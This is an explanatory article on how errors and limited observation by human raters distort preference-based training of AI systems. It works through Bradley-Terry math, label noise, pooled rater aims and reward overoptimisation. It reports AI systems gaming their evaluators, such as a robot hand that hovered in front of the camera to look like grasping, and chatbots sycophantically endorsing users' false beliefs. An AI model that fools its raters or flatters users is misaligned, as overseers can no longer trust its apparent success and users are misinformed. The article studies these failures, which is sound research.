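# How errors in human feedback and limited observation cause failures in preference-based training

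## How training from human preferences works and what it assumes about raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to specify that reward. In RLHF, people compare pairs of behaviours, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions supply the reward for training the system. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the method up to deep neural networks in 2017, on video games and simulated robots. Chatbot developers have since adopted it widely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the models tuned with RLHF or a variant of it.

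The 2017 work also produced an early example of the method failing, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, 2017). A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and human raters judged it from video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which the raters mistook for grasping. This required no intention to deceive, because clips that looked like a grasp won comparisons and training made such clips more common. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. This fix depended on someone noticing the problem and on a few lines being enough to supply the missing information.

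### From a comparison to a score

A system's policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, that it uses to choose what to do or say. Running the policy for one episode produces a trajectory, the full sequence of what happened, including steps that no one saw. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the policy began by acting at random. Software cut clips of one to two seconds from its trajectories and showed them to a rater in pairs. The rater marked one clip as better, called the two equally good, or declined to compare them, in which case the pair was left out of the data. A typical answer took three to five seconds. The answers were used to train a reward model, a network that gives each behaviour a score, while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to earn higher scores. These processes ran at the same time,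 so raters kept receiving clips of new behaviour.

The method needs little feedback. On the simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a rater less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and it produced a less elegant flip. But while the rater made those comparisons, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience, and for nearly all of it the reward was the reward model's prediction of what a rater would have said.

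To get from choices to scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how raters choose. Let the return, G, be the total value of a trajectory by the rater's own standards, if all the facts were known. The usual assumption, the Boltzmann model, is that a rater picks the better option more reliably the larger the difference in return:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (G(A) − G(B))))

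For choices between two options, this has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to derive scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings use the same idea. β measures how consistently the rater chooses the better option. At β = 1, the rater chooses at random between equally good options, but chooses the better one about 73% of the time when it is better by 1, 88% when it is better by 2, and 95% when it is better by 3. When β is near zero, every choice is almost random, and when β is very large, the rater almost never errs.

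Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the formula predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. This loss is 0.13 if the model scored the chosen clip 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scored it 2 points below. Fitting adjusts the scores to reduce these losses. Christiano and colleagues wrote the formula without β, which only changes the units of the score. They also modified it by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people have a constant chance of error that does not shrink to zero even when the right answer is obvious.

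The reward model's scores therefore track raters' choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the model approximates human preferences, not the true reward, which nobody observes.

### From a score to a policy

The procedure for language models has the same outline and has changed little. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still divides it into four stages: fine-tuning on example answers, collecting preferences, fitting the reward model, and running reinforcement learning against it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the same pipeline, again with the Bradley-Terry formula.

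In the last stage, developers do not let the policy chase the score without limit. They maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

average score − (1/η) × KL(new policy, starting policy)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. A larger optimisation strength, η, makes the penalty for that movement smaller. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Christiano and colleagues had already seen training go wrong outside the region that raters had judged. When they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, some agents playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points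 but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(η × score) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take a starting policy that gives a plain answer 90% of the time and an embellished one 10% of the time, and let the reward model score the embellished answer 2 points higher. At η = 1 the embellished answer rises to 45%. At η = 3 it reaches 98%. The arithmetic is the same whether the embellished answer earned those 2 points by being better or by fooling the raters. In practice Z is too expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible answer, so developers approach this policy by reinforcement learning instead of calculating it.

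Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the formula to express an answer's score in terms of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability. Substituting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) groups DPO and its descendants with RLHF as preference fine-tuning. They also belong together in the study of rater error, because DPO uses the same comparisons as RLHF and makes the same assumption about how raters choose.

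### What comparisons reveal in the ideal case

If raters choose as the Boltzmann model describes, their choices reveal a lot about the reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked which reward functions remain possible after a learner has seen unlimited data of a given kind. For Boltzmann comparisons of complete trajectories, they proved that the returns under any two remaining reward functions differ only by a constant that is the same for every trajectory.

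Lang and colleagues give the short version of the argument. The Boltzmann formula is one-to-one, so each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return. If raters pick A over B with probability p, then

G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p))

If β = 1 and raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, then A is worth 1 more than B, and B is worth 2 more than C. Setting C at 0 puts B at 2 and A at 3. C could also be set at 100, because adding the same amount to every trajectory raises every policy's expected return equally and doesn't change which policy is best. Many different step-by-step rewards add up to the same totals, and raters' comparisons of whole trajectories can't be used to distinguish between them. But the best policy depends only on the totals, so under these conditions the comparisons are enough to determine it.

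Training can infer how much better one outcome is than another because raters make mistakes. Under the Boltzmann model, raters err less often as the gap in return widens, so their error rate shows how wide the gap is. A rater who never erred would reveal only that A beats B and B beats C, which fits returns of 3, 2 and 0 as well as it fits 10, 2 and 0. The difference matters when outcomes depend on chance. Given a choice between B for certain and an even gamble on A or C, a policy should take B in the first case (2 against an average of 1.5) and gamble in the second (an average of 5 against 2). Skalse and colleagues find that error-free comparisons are insufficient in environments with chance outcomes.

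The guarantee has a good many premises:

- Raters see each trajectory in full. Lang and colleagues observe that earlier analyses took this for granted, although chatbots now consult web pages and run software tools out of the user's sight.
- Raters' choices follow the formula exactly. Skalse and colleagues say that their result leans very heavily on the precise form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of a difference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes a related point: a perfectly Boltzmann chooser would have to estimate the value of each option perfectly, so the model leaves no room for limited understanding.
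- β is known, and is the same for every comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a fixed β as the standard treatment and argues for letting the link between what people value and what they choose vary with context.
- One return function lies behind all the choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways for this to fail. Preferences can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when different qualities decide different comparisons. And raters can simply want different things, in which case pairwise choices cannot identify the mixture of preferences behind them.
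- The data are unlimited, so that the learner knows the exact choice probability for every pair. Christiano and colleagues had 700 human comparisons for a robotics task and 5,500 for an Atari game.
- The system goes on working in the environment where it trained. Comparisons place no constraint on the value of events that could not occur there.

Disagreement among raters is a different problem from error, since two people can want different things without either being mistaken. The other premises bear directly on error, and nobody defends them as literally true. Lang and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality "false in practice" but optimistic, and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad as those they derive for idealised ones. They do not prove this, and a less regular rater could make errors that happen to cancel out. Still, their expectation explains why theorists keep using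 the model to study failure. If training provably goes wrong with Boltzmann raters, the failure cannot be blamed on careless choices.

### Where raters fall short

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from the naive plan of showing a person every trajectory, asking for its return, and training on the answers. They treat the return as a weighted sum of features, which are the properties of a trajectory that the person cares about. The strength of each feature in the trajectory is multiplied by how much the person likes it. Three separate limits obstruct this plan.

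The rater may not see the whole trajectory. With the robot hand, the flat camera image made it hard for raters to judge the distance between hand and ball. Christiano and colleagues met the same limit in their robotics tasks, whose standard reward functions penalise large torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints. They removed the penalty because raters cannot see torque in a video and so could not be expected to teach it.

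A rater who can see everything may still be unable to judge it. In Lang and Forré's example, the rater can read every line of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture but may lack the competence to tell whether it is correct. Raters can also lack time or context. For example, the 2017 system never got past the first level of the Atari game Qbert when trained with human feedback. Its designers thought this might be because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate.

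Lastly, a rater who has seen and understood everything may still be unable to turn their values into a judgment. Few people could say that one backflip is worth 7.3 and another 6.8. RLHF asks for comparisons because a choice reflects the rater's values without the rater having to state them as a number. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. However, comparisons don't make up for missing information or competence. For example, a rater who can't tell from one video whether a robot is grasping an object or hovering near it gains little from seeing a second video.

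Lang and Forré interpret the robot hand example as a case of false belief. The raters wanted a grasp and rewarded what they mistakenly believed was one. If a grasp is worth 1 and a hover 0, a rater who is sure that the hover is a grasp values it at 1. Training then optimizes for a trajectory's apparent return, the return it seems to have, instead of its actual return. Lang and Forré propose correcting for this by explicitly modeling what the rater believes.

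The damage from raters' mistakes depends largely on whether the mistakes cancel out. Random errors in comparisons, such as a slip of the finger or a moment's inattention, are as likely to favour one kind of behaviour as another. Systematic errors are repeated in the same direction, so collecting more data does not remove them.

Suppose that a real grasp is worth 1 more than a hover and that β = 1. Raters with a clear view pick the grasp 73% of the time. If one answer in ten becomes a coin toss, the figure drops to 71%. Raters still favor the grasp, and a learning algorithm given the rate of coin tosses can recover the true gap. Suppose instead that the camera angle makes the hover look better than the grasp by 0.5. Raters then pick the hover 62% of the time. The observed share will typically be within about five percentage points of that figure in a sample of 100 comparisons, and within half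 a point in a sample of 10,000. The extra data makes the reward model's estimate more precise, but the model still ranks the hover above the grasp. Raters who had a perfect view and preferred the hover could have produced the same data.

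## How mistakes in single comparisons enter the learned reward

Suppose that raters choose as the Boltzmann model describes, but that a random share ε of their answers enters the data reversed. If P is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, A can win a comparison in two ways. Either the rater prefers A and the label is right, which has probability (1 − ε)P, or the rater prefers B and the label is wrong, which has probability ε(1 − P). Added together, these give

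observed preference for A = (1 − 2ε)P + ε

As long as ε is below 1/2, an option that raters prefer more than half the time also wins more than half the labels, so the order of any pair survives. At 1/2 the labels carry no information, and above 1/2 the order reverses. The strengths of the preferences do not survive even at low noise. With β = 1 and ε = 0.2, the figures are:

| True gap in return | Raters' actual preference | Share of labels | Inferred gap |
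|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 1.36 |

Large gaps shrink most, because A never wins more than 80% of the labels, however much better it is, and so the inferred gap stays below 1.39. Lower consistency alone does less damage, because halving β halves every inferred gap, which changes only the units of the score.

The uneven shrinking can change which policy is best when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose outcomes C, B and A are worth 0, 1 and 5. A policy can either take B for certain or gamble, getting A a quarter of the time and C otherwise. The gamble is better because it is worth 1.25 on average. If raters compared B with C and A with B, the learned rewards are 0.57 for B, 1.89 for A and 0.47 for the gamble, so training favours B. If they also compared A with C, the inferred gaps conflict, because the gaps of 0.57 between B and C and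 1.32 between A and B do not add up to the 1.36 between A and C. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the closest fit gives B 0.43 and the gamble 0.39, so training still favours B.

More data reduces sampling error but does not correct this distortion. The estimated gap between B and C converges to 0.57, even though the true gap is 1.

A developer who knew ε could recover the true share by subtracting ε from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2ε, which turns 64% back into 73%. Christiano and colleagues made this kind of correction by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Half of random answers are right by luck, so their assumption amounts to ε = 0.05. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of ε. If the true rate is 0.2 and the developer corrects for 0.05, the gap of 4 is estimated at about 1.5. If the developer corrects for 0.25, the corrected preference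 for A over B is 108%, which no gap in return could produce.

### Noisy labels in practice

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, asked how often a model trained with some labels flipped still ranks new pairs correctly. Their analysis covers DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same comparisons. They assume that the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, one for each right answer. If the clusters are tight and far apart and there is enough data, ranking errors stay close to zero until the noise rate ε nears one half. For less distinct clusters, the data needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at ε = 0.2, 25 at ε = 0.4 and 100 at ε = 0.45. The guarantee covers only the order of the answers, which is all that random flips preserve, so a model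 could meet it and still be badly wrong about how much better one answer is than another.

To test the theory, Im and Li fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, on statements about particular dispositions and flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels. Accuracy held up well for statements about willingness to make "acausal trades", which the model represented as two well-separated groups. It fell at lower noise rates for statements about wanting to remove safety precautions, where the groups were closer together. A smaller Llama model lost accuracy faster on both topics. How much a given noise rate reduces accuracy therefore depends on the topic and the model.

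It is uncertain how noisy real preference data is. Im and Li cite estimates of 25–30% noise in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of raters' choices between chatbot answers. If all of that noise were random flipping, no inferred reward gap in the dataset could exceed about 1.1. But such estimates depend on how the noise is detected. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) describes one method, which trains reward models on the data and looks for pairs where the models score the rejected answer above the chosen one. Such a pair may reflect a rater's slip or unusual taste, or an error in the reward model.

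Yeh and Li compared 13 methods of cleaning preference data on four public datasets by training Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned version. The most consistent method flagged a comparison when more than half of a committee of six public reward models preferred the rejected answer. The table shows the average score that a reward model outside the committee gave the trained model's answers.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged pairs flipped |
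|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Much of what counts as noise in these datasets is something other than a reversed label. Flipping the flagged labels halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF. If those labels were just reversed, flipping them should work at least as well as removing them, since it keeps more data. When Yeh and Li read 50 flagged comparisons from HelpSteer2, they found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Answers to these prompts tended to be generic or invented. They also found that some of the flagged labels were correct.

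The evidence on how much to remove is weaker. Yeh and Li put the best amount at 20–30%, but their results vary. On UltraFeedback, removing the pairs with the smallest reward gaps lowered the average score at every rate they tried, from 10% to 40%. When GPT-4o judged the answers, the cleaned versions usually won or tied more than half the time, but this does not establish an improvement because ties were counted in their favour. The datasets have no verified labels, so nobody knows what share of the flagged comparisons was wrong. Reward models did both the flagging and the scoring, so a bias they share would look like a gain in quality.

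Developers can also change the loss instead of cleaning the data. Im and Li list several versions of DPO for noisy labels, among them cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO. Although rDPO is designed to withstand label noise, in the cleaning benchmark it scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four real datasets before cleaning (4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF). Removing the flagged pairs improved rDPO's results on all four. The benchmark's purpose was to compare cleaning methods, however, and rDPO might have done better with other settings.

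### Errors that depend on the content

The flip formula uses one ε for every comparison, but real raters may be reliable on everyday questions and close to guessing on technical ones. Suppose they flip none of their labels on everyday questions and 40% on technical ones, and that the good answer is worth 2 more than the bad one in both cases. The reward model then learns a gap of 2 for everyday questions and 0.31 for technical ones. If the starting policy gives the good answer half the time, training at η = 1 raises that to 88% on everyday questions but only to 58% on technical ones, even though raters preferred the good answer in both cases.

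The average noise rate can also be low when raters are usually wrong about some comparisons. Suppose raters get 60% of labels wrong on a fifth of the comparisons and 10% wrong on the rest. The overall rate is 20%, well below one half, but the reward model learns the wrong order on that fifth. Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold with the average rate when the chance of a flip varies from one example to another. That is reasonable in their setting, where a single boundary separates all the data, but it doesn't cover a distinct kind of content on which raters are usually wrong. Errors on such content are systematic, so collecting more labels reinforces them.

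### Pooling raters with different aims

Reward models can also go wrong when no rater makes a mistake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following.

They illustrate it with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose reading about the grant has a value of -1 for 80% of users and 10 for the other 20%. Including the information then has an average value of 1.2 per user, but responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to give them lower scores.

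Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two options, standard training ranks them by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it wins when raters compare it with the other options. At the best fit, no small change to an option's score can reduce the loss, which makes the option's average predicted win rate equal to its average observed win rate, apart from a small correction for regularisation. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so ranking options by score is the same as ranking them by their average observed win rate, which is their Borda count.

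Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and every rater chooses consistently.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B receives the highest score, although A beats both rivals head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of Borda count. Nobody ranks answer C first, yet removing it from the data would make A win by 60 to 40. The majority could also make A win by claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence the model therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

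Whether B is the wrong choice depends on how strongly each group prefers one option to another, which these comparisons don't record. If the majority values A, B and C at 3, 2 and 0 and the minority values them at 0, 3 and 2, then B is worth 2.4 on average and A is worth 1.8. If the majority's values are 10, 1 and 0 and the minority's are 0, 2 and 1, then A is worth 6 on average and B is worth 1.4. Both cases produce the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with hidden context of this kind, no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

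Their theorem also separates harmless from harmful noise in a single rater's judgements. If each option's apparent value varies independently around its true value, and in the same way for every option, the learned ranking matches the true one. Ordinary bell-shaped noise meets this condition. The learned ranking can be wrong when some options are harder to judge than others, even if the errors average out to zero. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Raters value an option below 0.8 at exactly its number. They value an option from 0.8 upwards at either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability, so its average value is still its number. Option 1 has the highest average value but wins only 55% of its comparisons, the same as option 0.45, while an option just below 0.8 wins 90%. The scores learned from simulated comparisons closely followed these win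 rates, so training on them would favour an option that is easy to judge over a better one that is hard to judge.

The exact Borda result assumes unlimited data, every pair compared equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give each option any score. Chatbot training meets none of these conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce an enormous range of answers and changes as raters' judgements come in. Experiments are therefore needed to establish how relevant the result is in practice.

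Raters judged half of the comparisons in the HH-RLHF dataset for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both together. They tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

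The researchers then fitted a range of possible scores to each answer instead of a single score. Ranking answers by the low end of that range penalises those on which the two aims conflict. In the better of two versions, this cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Ranking by the middle of the range gave a worse jailbreak figure than standard training, so the benefit came from ranking by the low end. All these figures describe a reward model's choices between prepared answers, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on the scores.

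Giving the reward model each rater's aim does not necessarily solve the problem, because raters with different aims may also judge different material. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who ask specialised questions and like detailed, technical answers. Data from these experts does not show what a layperson would want in reply to the same question.

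One test of the effect used HH-RLHF, where raters judging harmlessness mostly saw prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Although the reward models received each rater's aim as an input, all three designs scored just under 55% when the test paired an aim with the other kind of prompt. Guessing would score 50%. The models failed because the original data contained no examples of these mixed cases. Accuracy improved once the training data included them, but their labels were synthetic, so the size of the improvement with human raters is unknown.

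### From a small average error to a bad policy

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons like those it was trained on. A low average error there does not guarantee a good policy, because optimisation changes which behaviours are common. For example, a reward model might correctly score every ordinary answer as 0 but give 5 to one answer in 10,000 that is worth −5. The average error over the starting policy's answers is 0.001. Training then multiplies the bad answer's starting probability by exp(5η), before rescaling, where η is the strength of optimisation.

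| Optimisation strength η | Share of bad answers | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | −0.0005 |
| 1 | 1.5% | −0.07 |
| 2 | 69% | −3.4 |
| 3 | 99.7% | −5.0 |

Five thousand comparisons contain 10,000 answers. The bad answer would appear among them once on average, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If it appeared once, a single label could largely decide its score, unless the network had learned something relevant from similar answers. Training would then search for high-scoring answers far more thoroughly than the comparisons had tested the scores.

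*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound that separates two sources of harm: the reward model's error on its training data, and the distance between the policy's behaviour and that data. A simple version is

error in the policy's estimated value ≤ √(mean squared error on the data × coverage factor)

The coverage factor is the average, over the data, of the squared ratio between the policy's probability of each behaviour and that behaviour's probability in the data. It is 1 if the policy matches the data. In the example it reaches about 4,700 at η = 2, which is enough to turn a mean squared error of 0.01 into an error of 6.9 in the policy's value. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a similar bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. Bounded rewards limit the error on the data, but the coverage factor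 can still be arbitrarily large.

A reward model can be informative on the data and still cause training to make the policy worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The starting policy produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because it partly rewards an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the third output. Across the starting policy's outputs, higher scores still tend to go with higher acceptability. Training shifts the policy toward high-scoring outputs, and η sets how strongly. Average acceptability rises from 0.743 before training to 0.86 at η = 30, as the first output displaces the second, so a developer who checked at that point would see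 only improvement. Acceptability then falls to 0.78 at η = 100 and 0.55 at η = 200, and approaches 0.4 as the third output takes over.

Even with accurate labels, a reward model can be unreliable if two qualities usually occur together in the training data, because raters' choices then contain little evidence about which one matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated preferences from a fixed formula that gave a quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions. They trained reward models on data in which the two qualities were correlated to varying degrees. At a correlation of 0.6, accuracy was 67.8% on new examples of the same kind but 59.7% on examples where one quality tended to be high when the other was low. The correlation in UltraFeedback, the full dataset they drew on, is 0.63. A policy that trades one quality for the other produces responses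 that the reward model scores less reliably.

If the reward model is wrong by at most δ on every behaviour, the policy it ranks highest is guaranteed to fall short of the best policy by at most 2δ, because the model can overrate the chosen policy by at most δ and underrate the best one by at most δ. A low average error implies such a limit only if no behaviour is too rare in the data. When the rarest behaviour has probability 1/10,000, the average error must be below 0.00001 to ensure that no single error exceeds 0.1. That might be feasible for a system with a few dozen possible actions, but it is infeasible for a chatbot, since even a 20-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 10⁶⁰ possible forms.

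Limiting optimisation with a KL penalty also limits how much reward errors can grow. If the data comes from the starting policy and the scores span a range R, the probability of any answer can grow by at most a factor of exp(η × R), and so can the average error. For R = 5 and η = 1 the factor is 148, so an average error of 0.001 stays below 0.15. For η = 2 the factor is about 22,000, which raises the bound to about 22, too loose to be useful. The KL penalty therefore protects against reward errors only when optimisation is weak, and weak optimisation also gives up some of the improvement that an accurate reward would bring.

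Developers can also update the comparison data as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did by collecting comparisons throughout training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that provides part of the benefit without new labels. The method retrains the reward model at intervals and gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current output, which improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. However, reweighting cannot supply evidence about an answer that never appeared in the data. *How to post-train on a surrogate* instead proposes choosing which outputs to label to keep the coverage factor low. Its analysis assumes that the new labels reflect the true reward. If raters mistakenly favour the same behaviour that training has found, labelling more examples of it will confirm its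 high score.

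## How a bias shared by raters is learned and enlarged

Sycophancy is the best-studied behaviour that researchers attribute to systematic error by raters. A sycophantic chatbot endorses a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. If raters tend to choose agreeable answers over accurate ones, a reward model fitted to their choices scores agreement too highly, and training then makes the chatbot agree more often. Researchers have measured several steps in this process, but they dispute how much of the sycophancy in today's chatbots it explains.

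### What raters' choices reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all since replaced. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The developers had trained all five chatbots on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in raters' choices.

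They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They coded a feature as +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 for a tie. Then they fitted

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … )))

where each φ is a feature's code and each α is the weight that best explains the choices. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in score written as a weighted sum of features. It predicted 71.3% of choices that the researchers had held back, against about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

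With all other features equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but sounding authoritative mattered more in some of the checks that left out part of the data or one of the features. Truthfulness also helped an answer to win. Matching the user's beliefs conflicts with truthfulness only when the user is wrong, and the regression did not examine those cases separately. It is therefore evidence that raters reward agreement in general, which presumably includes agreement with users who were right.

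In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues studied responses to users who were wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and generated answers that endorsed or corrected each one. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers, who did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, mostly chose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The endorsements had an advantage because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. The crowd-workers may also have erred because a convincing wrong answer fooled them, rather than because they liked agreement.

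### From raters' choices to the policy's behaviour

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out what optimisation does to an advantage such as this six-point one. It considers prompts in which the user holds a false view. Let A = 1 for an answer that endorses the view and A = 0 for one that corrects it. A policy's sycophancy is then the average of A over its answers.

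Let the weight w = exp(η × score) be the factor by which training multiplies an answer's starting probability, before dividing by Z, which is the average weight under the starting policy. The new average of A is therefore the starting policy's average of A × w, divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of A gives

change in sycophancy = (average of A × w − average of A × average of w) / Z = Cov(A, w) / Z

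Cov is the covariance, which is positive here if agreeing answers carry more weight on average than correcting ones. The result is exact for the ideal optimised policy. It also holds for other behaviours if A instead records, for example, whether an answer contains flattery or a made-up reference.

Now let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. The formula becomes

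change in sycophancy = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

The factor p × (1 − p) is zero if the starting policy never agrees with the false view, and small if it rarely does. In this idealised setting, optimisation can make agreement more frequent only if the starting policy already agrees some of the time.

Suppose that raters pick the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing answers get the same score, as do all correcting answers. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5 to 1, so the reward model scores agreeing answers higher by ln 1.5, or 0.41. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.41 × η), or 1.5 to the power η, which is about 7.6 at η = 5. If the starting policy agrees 30% of the time, training raises its odds of agreeing from 0.43 to 3.25, so it then agrees about 76% of the time.

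| Raters pick the agreeing answer | Policy agrees at η = 1 | At η = 5 | At η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 22% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 56% | 35% | 59% | 83% |
| 60% | 39% | 76% | 96% |

The largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer 56% of the time. At η = 5, even this preference raises the policy's rate of agreement from 30% to 59%. Random error in the labels does not cancel the bias. Flipping a fifth of the labels reduces a 60% preference to 56%, so agreement grows more slowly but still grows. If raters slightly prefer answers that correct the user, the same optimisation almost eliminates sycophancy.

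### When the average score misleads

In real data, scores vary among agreeing answers. If η is small, w is close to 1 + η × score, so only average scores matter. Sycophancy then rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference in average scores the "mean reward gap".

As η grows, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few extreme answers can outweigh all the others. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1 and every correcting answer scores 0, except for a rare few that score very high. Suppose that one correcting answer in 100 scores 5. Agreeing answers then have the higher average score, 1 against 0.05. The table shows how often the policy agrees in this case and in its mirror image, where the rare high scores belong to agreeing answers. In both cases, the policy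 starts out agreeing 30% of the time.

| Optimisation strength η | 1% of correcting answers score 5 | 1% of agreeing answers score 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 22% |
| 1 | 32% | 28% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 93% |

The reverse case is the dangerous one, because a developer who optimised gently would see sycophancy fall from 30% to 22% and could reasonably conclude that the reward model favours correction. Quadrupling η would then produce a policy that agrees with almost every false view.

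To connect the mean reward gap to raters, Shapira and colleagues define a statistic on mixed pairs, meaning comparisons between one agreeing and one correcting answer:

B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P))

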